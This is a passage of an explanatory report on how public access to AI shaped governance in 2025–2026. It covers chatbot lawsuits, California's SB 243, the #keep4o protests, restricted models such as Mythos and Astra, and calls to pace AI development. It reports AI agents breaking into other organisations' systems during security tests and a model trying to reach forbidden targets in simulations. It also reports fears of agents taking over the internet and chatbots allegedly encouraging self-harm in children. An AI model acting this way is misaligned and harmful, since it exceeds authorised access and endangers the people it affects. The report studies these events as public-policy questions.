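The American consultations both support and complicate her claim. They were open to everyone, and thousands of people raised a question of purpose that the government had not emphasised: whether AI should replace the artists whose work made it possible. But participants had limited visible influence. The developers' panels were less open, but a few of their suggestions did change a company's rules, though only on questions the company had chosen.

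Citizens' assemblies come closer to what Ulnicane wants, because they give randomly chosen people time to learn and deliberate. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty residents met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for Europe's use of AI. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could not affect its main terms. In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal on a public forum about AI agents, which could advise the companies but not bind them.

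*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) examines a newer idea, which is to let AI agents represent people in such discussions. This could bring in people who have no time to attend a panel or write a letter. It would also make responses even harder to count, since officials would need to know whether each person had approved what the agent said or the agent had only imitated the views of similar people.

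The contrast Ulnicane describes may not be unique to AI. Millions of people take medicines and fly in aircraft without helping to write the safety tests for either, and few of them consider this a paradox. Wide use is a stronger argument for public involvement in deciding what a technology is for, or who bears its burdens, than in designing a test. But deciding how much evidence of safety a developer must provide before release partly means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and specialists have no special authority on that.

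Wide use of AI tools also does not by itself determine how much power the public has. In November 2026, local voters rejected data centres in one ballot after another. They had this power because state and local law already provided for such votes, and they would have had it even if few of them had ever used a chatbot. No comparable procedure lets voters decide whether a company may release a model.

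## Campaigns by the families and users of companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that can keep up a relationship with its user over many conversations. Families who believe that such a chatbot harmed a child have asked courts and legislatures to restrict the product, while users who had grown attached to one have protested when its developer changed or withdrew it. Some campaigns by each group concerned the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default from May 2024 to August 2025.

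### From the first lawsuits to the Senate

Character.AI, a Californian start-up, runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company neither notified her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, from California, sued OpenAI after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT for months.

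Public access to chatbots led these parents to act, but they learned about the chatbots through their children's use rather than their own. The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that the Raines did not know their son was in crisis until they found the conversations on his phone after his death. Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose 13-year-old daughter died in November 2023, found out what Character.AI's chatbots had written only when police analysed the phone, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

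On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer. Such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law (Lennett, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after deployment (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, 2025).

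Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee, along with a mother whose son had survived, a child-safety advocate and a psychologist. According to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, all five said chatbots needed some form of safety-testing requirement, and possibly age checks. The parents knew about the dangers from products already on the market, but they asked for more than remedies after release. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) later wrote to the senators that standards for teenagers' chatbots should put safety and mental health ahead of profit or engagement.

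The companies reacted quickly. Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that, before the hearing, OpenAI announced it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and would use age-verification technology to keep them off the adult version. The testimony cannot have caused the FTC inquiry, which came first, but the earlier lawsuits and the news coverage of them could have.

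### What California's SB 243 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. The bill had been advancing since at least June, so the Senate hearing did not start it. The Los Angeles Times credits the high-profile lawsuits with prompting California's politicians to act. New York had passed a law with similar safety provisions earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

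The duties below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). An "operator" is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state.

| What an operator must do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| Have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referral of users at risk to crisis services. Without one, the chatbot may not engage with users. | Partly pre-deployment |
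| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct | Partly pre-deployment |
| Publish details of the suicide protocol | Post-deployment |
| Tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for a human | Post-deployment |
| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break | Post-deployment |
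| Warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Post-deployment |
| From July 2027, report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and protocols | Post-deployment |

Once a chatbot is deployed, anyone injured by a violation can also sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

The first two duties are partly pre-deployment measures because an operator must prepare for them before anyone uses the chatbot. But the law requires no safety test, and no official has to approve the protocol. The duties to minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, and the operator does not have to check. California therefore required less than the five Senate witnesses wanted.

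Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis on the California Legislature's website, one version would have required regular audits by an independent third party, and a California Assembly committee noted that operators would have had to publish a summary of the findings. Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) describes a version that also restricted the use of chatbots to increase user engagement. Legislators dropped both provisions. The audits would have covered platforms already in operation, and neither provision would have required testing before release.

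### Settlements, more bills and more lawsuits

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's lawsuit and several others, including the Montoyas', so no trial established whether the companies were liable for the deaths. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, as The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports. The company had introduced new limits for minors. That October it filed for bankruptcy, citing legal and regulatory difficulties among others, though it still had more than 20 million monthly users.

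More than twenty states then asked that any sale of Character.AI include safeguards for children and for users' private conversations. The states' investigation of the company had followed a 2024 lawsuit over a child's death, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence of influence because it links a family's lawsuit to an investigation that officials were still pursuing two years later.

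By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned against a "moral panic" and preferred parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification or bans. The Dutch researchers who found no such panic over ChatGPT in 2023 had suggested that one might come once children used it widely.

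A bereaved parent may persuade a legislature to act on chatbots, but families did not control what went into these bills, including which chatbots they covered. Montoya approached legislators in Colorado to help design a law, but NPR found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills. Several states modelled theirs on SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry. Some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots from their rules.

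A Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on AI chatbots championed by Senator Josh Hawley. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* attributes the vote to the families' testimony. Other Senate proposals on children's online safety, covering chatbots and addictive design, advanced in August 2026. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they conflicted with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". In September, NPR reported that there was still no federal law governing AI systems or their developers.

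The courts remained easier to reach than Congress. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued the company on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect children.

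Most of the eight states' demands concerned a product in use, such as civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young people. But Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also asked for a limit on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that such models are aligned with human values. The limit would apply long before release. Critch hoped for this sort of step from the faults of a familiar product to the dangers of future systems.

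This is only one example, though. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight states had coordinated, used the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the demand may have come from a few lawyers. OpenAI's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, which may have contributed more to the demand than the children's cases did. No court had established the states' allegations when they sued.

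### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some of them describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The company later acknowledged that some people needed more time to change over and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite larger protests.

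Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages. Wu used a language model to classify the demands in the posts, and it identified at least one explicit demand in 27,560 of them.

| Demand | Share of posts with any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
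| OpenAI should restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| OpenAI should stop or undo changes to how the model behaves | 21% |
| Users should have more control over which model they use | 20% |
| People should stop portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Society should respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| OpenAI should give fair notice and provide an adequate replacement | 12% |
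| OpenAI should preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

These figures are approximate. Wu had checked the coding of users' reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o on 200 posts with one human coder, but had not yet tested the coding of their demands in the same way. The posts came from people who cared enough to use the hashtag, about ten times each on average. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so these accounts represent at most one in 100,000 of them, although others may have protested elsewhere or objected without posting.

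Most of this was product feedback on an unusually large scale, because the protesters wanted a company to change its decision. None of Wu's categories is a demand for or against a law. Some posts raised general questions that a regulator could take up, such as how much power a developer should have over a model that people have come to rely on. The first protest was quite effective as feedback, since it gave users another six months with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

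The users' demands conflicted with the families' most clearly over changes to the model's behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT might switch from the user's chosen model to another when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. A parent may see this as a basic precaution, but many of GPT-4o's users felt that OpenAI had taken away the model they wanted just when they needed it. Wu's third category covers objections to such switching and to safety mechanisms, among other changes.

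OpenAI also considered some of the attachment unhealthy, and presented GPT-5 as reducing emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Users of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly in 2023, when its developer scaled back romantic features. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that many of them felt "a profound sense of loss".

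Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal and classified 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts as expressing emotional attachment. Naito argues that attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can change a system without a severe backlash. This is plausible and resembles Collingridge's point about dependence. But although the paper's subtitle mentions "regulatory acceptance", Naito did not measure anyone's opinion of regulation. The posts show anger at a company's decision, and people angry with a company may want more regulation of it.

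### Whether attachment protects companies from regulation

The political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, proposed a reason to expect users to oppose regulation. They studied firms such as Google, Amazon and Uber, and called their advantage "platform power". It works in three steps:

1. A service becomes part of many people's daily lives, so that they both depend on it and like it. The combination is unusual. People depend on their electricity company without liking it, and they like Lego without depending on it.
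2. Politicians expect voters to punish anyone who takes the service away or makes it less convenient.
3. They therefore avoid proposing strict rules, even if the company has not lobbied them or threatened to invest elsewhere.

Culpepper and Thelen expected this protection to fail when an issue sets consumers' interests against the company's, or when an event leads people to think as citizens instead of customers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the large platforms. The public outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law that had attracted little attention until then.

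The GPT-4o protests support the first step of the argument, since some people clearly liked and depended on a chatbot. But they do not show that this attachment protected OpenAI. Uber's customers can defend a service that Uber wants to keep selling, but GPT-4o's users were loyal to a model that OpenAI wanted to withdraw, and that loyalty turned them against the company. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, the protests are closer to a breakdown of the alliance between a platform and its users than to an example of it.

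A better test would be a law or court order that forced a company to change a chatbot people loved. If a court granted the eight states' request to change how ChatGPT treats young users, adults' conversations might become more restricted too. Users who opposed OpenAI's safety switching might then side with OpenAI against the states.

The legislative record so far is mixed. States passed chatbot laws while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the senators who approved the GUARD Act unanimously can't have been very afraid of upsetting them. The children's cases fit both situations in which Culpepper and Thelen expected platforms' protection to fail, because they set families against companies and made chatbots a matter of public safety. But some of the new laws exempt the most popular chatbots, whose companies should have the most platform power. NPR's account points to companies'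 help in drafting the bills, which is ordinary lobbying. Legislators may also have been reluctant to annoy users, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Culpepper and Thelen also expected platforms to take their case to the public more often than other businesses do. In the Good Authority interview *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen explained how Uber uses its app to mobilise customers against unwelcome rules. Google had also used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. No clear case has emerged of an AI company asking its chatbot's users to oppose a law in this way.

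OpenAI came closest to a campaign like Uber's in December 2025, when it proposed a California ballot initiative on companion chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the initiative as a direct appeal to voters. It would have set safety and reporting requirements, particularly to protect minors. OpenAI addressed voters in general and promised protection, whereas Uber had warned its customers that they might lose a service.

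In March 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and a coalition that included child-safety advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative because they thought it would protect children too narrowly and limit families' ability to sue. According to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, child-safety organisers also said they were surprised to learn that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which was seeking the organisers' endorsement.

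Users of smaller AI services have also opposed a law, though on a modest scale. In 2025 the character-chatbot site JanitorAI blocked visitors from the UK because it had not introduced the age checks required by the Online Safety Act, according to its *FAQ* (2025). A British user petitioned against the Act's effect on Civitai, a site for AI images, and the petition, *Stop UK Government's Unjust Censorship*, gained 1,507 supporters. These people were defending their access to AI services against a government, as Culpepper and Thelen would expect, but they were too few to worry many politicians.

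### Sexual images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used X's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of those harmed had never used Grok. Like the parents who sued Character.AI and OpenAI, they had a reason to care about AI rules because of how other people used it. An opinion poll would count people in this position as non-users, although AI had affected them more than it had most users.

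The EU's ban on AI systems that generate such images applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The ban was probably easier to pass than a strict law on companion chatbots would have been. Culpepper and Thelen note that consumers have little reason to oppose a rule that keeps a service convenient, and most people can go on using a chatbot as before if it refuses to make sexual images of strangers. A limit on how warmly a chatbot may talk to a lonely adult would change the feature some users value most.

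In all of these cases, people acted because of harm or loss, not because they were satisfied users. The families mostly sought measures that apply after a model's release, such as protection for minors and damages, but they also asked the Senate for safety tests. GPT-4o's users wanted access, choice, notice and explanations, all of which concern a model already in use. Their good experience with the chatbot gave them a strong reason to keep it, but little reason to ask how a developer should test the next model.

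## Government and public attention to models with restricted access

Anyone could use the chatbots in those lawsuits and protests, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. That same week, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with the chiefs of major banks, according to Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026). Such attention to a restricted model would be surprising if people engaged with AI governance mainly because they had used AI tools.

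### Who could use Mythos and Astra

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care, provided they met Anthropic's security requirements. This brought the total to roughly 200 organisations, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

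In early June Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, which offered similar abilities to the public but had safeguards to block or limit its help in risky areas. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that this arrangement continued into November, with the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted-access Mythos 5.2 sharing one underlying model.

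OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this as being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned to release Astra widely with safeguards, but to give its advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first. Organisations doing defensive work would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

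Mythos Preview is the better test of whether engagement needs public access, because the public had no version of it to try until Fable 5 came out. By autumn, however, many people could use a restricted form of the strongest models.

### The US government's response to Mythos

Officials worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that warnings about payment systems helped draw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent into AI policy. Banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. A week after the emergency meeting, the Treasury was seeking access to Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

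On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their most capable models for voluntary government cybersecurity tests. Agencies would have up to 30 days to test a model before the developer gave it to anyone outside the government, according to *Trump signs AI executive order amid security fears* (Rozen, 2026). In January 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests. Gold (2026) writes in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that the administration's shift away from its hands-off approach began with the unveiling of Mythos.

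Officials became more interested in checks before release because of a model that almost nobody could use. But the companies had more influence on the executive order than the public did. Gold reported that a May draft had allowed 90 days for the review and that many AI companies preferred a shorter period. Major developers, including Anthropic, worked directly with the White House on the text. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) gives his own explanation, that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. The final order also ruled out using the voluntary scheme to create a mandatory licence.

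Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter's origin.

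Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had examined a demonstration that found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Crosman's *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (2026) reported that the company began restoring Fable 5 around 1 July, with extra safeguards that pass some security-related requests to an older model.

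The directive was a post-deployment measure because it withdrew a model already in use. It is also some evidence against Collingridge's expectation that governments will find it hard to restrict a popular technology. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the government removed it in an evening. But Fable 5 was only days old, so people had hardly had time to depend on it. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

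BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity experts asked the administration to ease its limits on Mythos. Their request is also a form of participation in policy. Defenders who want to repair software before an attack have good reason to ask for wider access.

### The July break-in and the employees' letter

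While OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, and it reported another case in September, according to Anderson Morris in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

Customers could not have found this danger by using ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack that the agents under test made on Hugging Face. In later simulations without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model before Astra, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These results are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but ordinary users cannot obtain them.

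On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories came from nearly a dozen companies and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the letter (CNA, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

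The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development, which would take effect well before any release, but did not ask them to do so yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considered this distinction important to the letter's success, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to intervene.

The break-in may have led more people to sign the letter, but probably did not inspire it. The letter does not mention Hugging Face. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

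The letter partly supports OpenAI's original argument for iterative deployment, that experience of AI leads people to ask for rules, since few people have more experience of AI than the employees who build it. But they gained that experience inside the companies, often with systems the public could not use, and could have gained it even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Some people also take jobs at these companies because they already worry about AI, which could explain part of the response.

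### Warnings from the companies in September

OpenAI's next call for regulation came on 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote of "a closing window" for establishing safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. In 2023 the company had argued that gradual release would give society time to make rules, but Lehane now wanted Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, including common tests and independent assessment of the most capable models.

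He also endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots for young people and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He cited Astra and AI's growing role in research as reasons for urgency. Like the employees, OpenAI was responding largely to what it had seen during development.

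Astra's effect on governments is hard to separate from that of the break-in, which did not involve Astra. On 7 August, when the break-in was still recent news, OpenAI first warned that Astra might reach the Critical level, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Lehane noted that several safety proposals were taking shape in Congress, but lawmakers had reasons to support them that were unrelated to Astra.

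Three days after Lehane's article, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He did not ask companies to stop training models altogether. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

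Amodei proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises:

1. Each leading developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government involvement where necessary.
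3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which Amodei thought would be much harder.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside evaluators' access would be permanent. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, the gap between the AI that people use and the AI that most needs governing would grow.

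The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Six days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that skipped an audit would risk its reputation but no legal penalty.

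| Date in 2026 | Action | Who acted | Was it about checks or limits before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Letter on pacing AI | Employees and executives | Yes, tools to slow development if necessary |
| 9 September | OpenAI's call for national rules | A company | Mostly, though it also covered incident reports and products for children |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | A chief executive | Yes, outside evaluation during training and a slower pace |
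| 23 September | Security Council briefing | Two chief executives | Not clearly; they warned about AI's risks |
| 29 September | White House accord | The president and six companies | Partly, through voluntary controls and audits |
| November | Amodei's second essay | A chief executive | Yes, principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps |

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reported that Amodei set out five elements as a minimum for legislation and opposed broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state rules. thezvi was less confident that careful work by developers could make the risk small, and considered even Anthropic's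 standards inadequate.

Ordinary users did not initiate any of these actions. The demands came mostly from people with privileged access to the models. Public access may still have helped if the companies and the president thought voters wanted them to act.

### When the public began to treat AI as a priority

The share of Americans who placed AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose by an average of half a percentage point a month from December 2025 to August 2026, and by five points a month from August to October.

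Most of the dramatic news about restricted models came in the first period. By August the public could have heard about Mythos, the bank meeting, the suspension of Fable and the attack on Hugging Face, yet only about one person in nine ranked AI among the top five issues. That share rose faster as Astra appeared, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, OpenAI paused training and candidates campaigned for the midterm elections. The timing suggests that repeated warnings from AI companies, or the campaign, mattered more than the first incidents. But people may need several incidents before they rank a new subject above familiar ones, and monthly polls can't separate that delay from the effect of later news.

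In October Navigator Research asked Americans which two aspects of AI concerned them most. Safety and security came first, with 44%, while the economy and the effects on society each had 35%. This fits the view that security incidents drove the rise in priority. But the safety and security option covered scams as well as cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Some people who chose it may have been thinking of scams they had encountered themselves and never have heard of Mythos.

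Fear for jobs probably contributed as well. People uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more often anxious than hopeful about AI (49% to 23%), while economically confident people were more hopeful. That comparison doesn't show whether economic fears grew between August and October. Navigator would need to repeat the question about people's main concerns to find out.

Data centres are a weaker explanation for the sudden rise. Opposition to building them nearby had already risen sharply by the summer, when AI was still a low national priority. Higher energy costs were on Navigator's list of possible concerns but did not reach the top three. Data centres may have affected the ranking more in the autumn, when campaigns and ballot measures linked local electricity bills to AI.

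### Whether people would have cared without mass access

Supporters of early release can reply that Mythos, which the public could not use, frightened people only because years of public access to other models had shown them what AI could do. A voter who has watched ChatGPT write a working program can easily imagine a stronger model finding flaws in a bank's software, but might have dismissed the idea as science fiction in 2019.

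This is plausible even though AI use changed little during the autumn, because people's earlier experience with AI may have made them more responsive to the news. Testing this would require comparing users with non-users, which Navigator's report does not do.

GPT-2 offers a rough comparison with Mythos. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, and the response came mostly from specialists. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026, the Treasury was paying attention within days. The public had more experience with AI by then, but the models' capabilities also differed greatly. GPT-2 could write a convincing page of text on some attempts, whereas Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Treasury officials would have had reason to worry about Mythos even if nobody outside Anthropic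 had ever used a language model.

People can also care about technologies they have never used. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, many people with no direct experience of nuclear power opposed it. But that accident killed people and spread radiation across Europe, while the break-in at Hugging Face caused no comparable harm. When the harm is less visible, experience with a related product may do more to persuade people that a warning is realistic.

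Public access therefore probably mattered more to the public's response than to the government's. Officials can ask a bank or a developer for a briefing, and they have a duty to protect the payment system whether or not voters are interested. Most people can rely only on the news and their own experience.

### Relying on developers' accounts

Restricting access hinders public debate because outsiders must rely on what the developer tells them. Even powerful outsiders can be in this position. The Federal Reserve lacked access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after it warned banks about the model, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Meanwhile, other institutions used their access to begin fixing vulnerabilities.

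Developers also have commercial reasons to describe a model as both dangerous and useful. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI was announcing Astra's ability to break into systems, it saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Such warnings can be accurate and still help sell a company's products. Policy proposals can also serve companies' commercial interests. In June OpenAI called for mandatory government testing before release, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

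Government testing reduces this dependence for officials, but not necessarily for voters, who would have to decide whom to trust if officials and a developer disagreed about a secret test. Under Trump's order, agencies would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for review, and would help choose the partners that get early access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that an administration could use such powers against a company it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

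The argument over Fable 5 shows the advantage of wider access. Anthropic could answer the government by saying that other public models found the same flaws, and independent security researchers could check such a claim themselves. They could check a claim about Mythos Preview only if Anthropic admitted them to the programme. Even so, the public learned little from Fable that could have settled the argument. Most chatbot users lack the skills to test whether a model can break into a bank, and releasing the model without safeguards so that more people could try would create the danger that the restriction was meant to prevent.

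The evaluators Amodei proposed could give the public better information without giving everyone the model. They would also suit public opinion. In Navigator's October poll, far more people trusted independent experts to regulate AI than trusted AI companies (21%). Much would depend on who selected and paid the evaluators. If a company could stop them from publishing a critical report, voters would still rely on the company's account.
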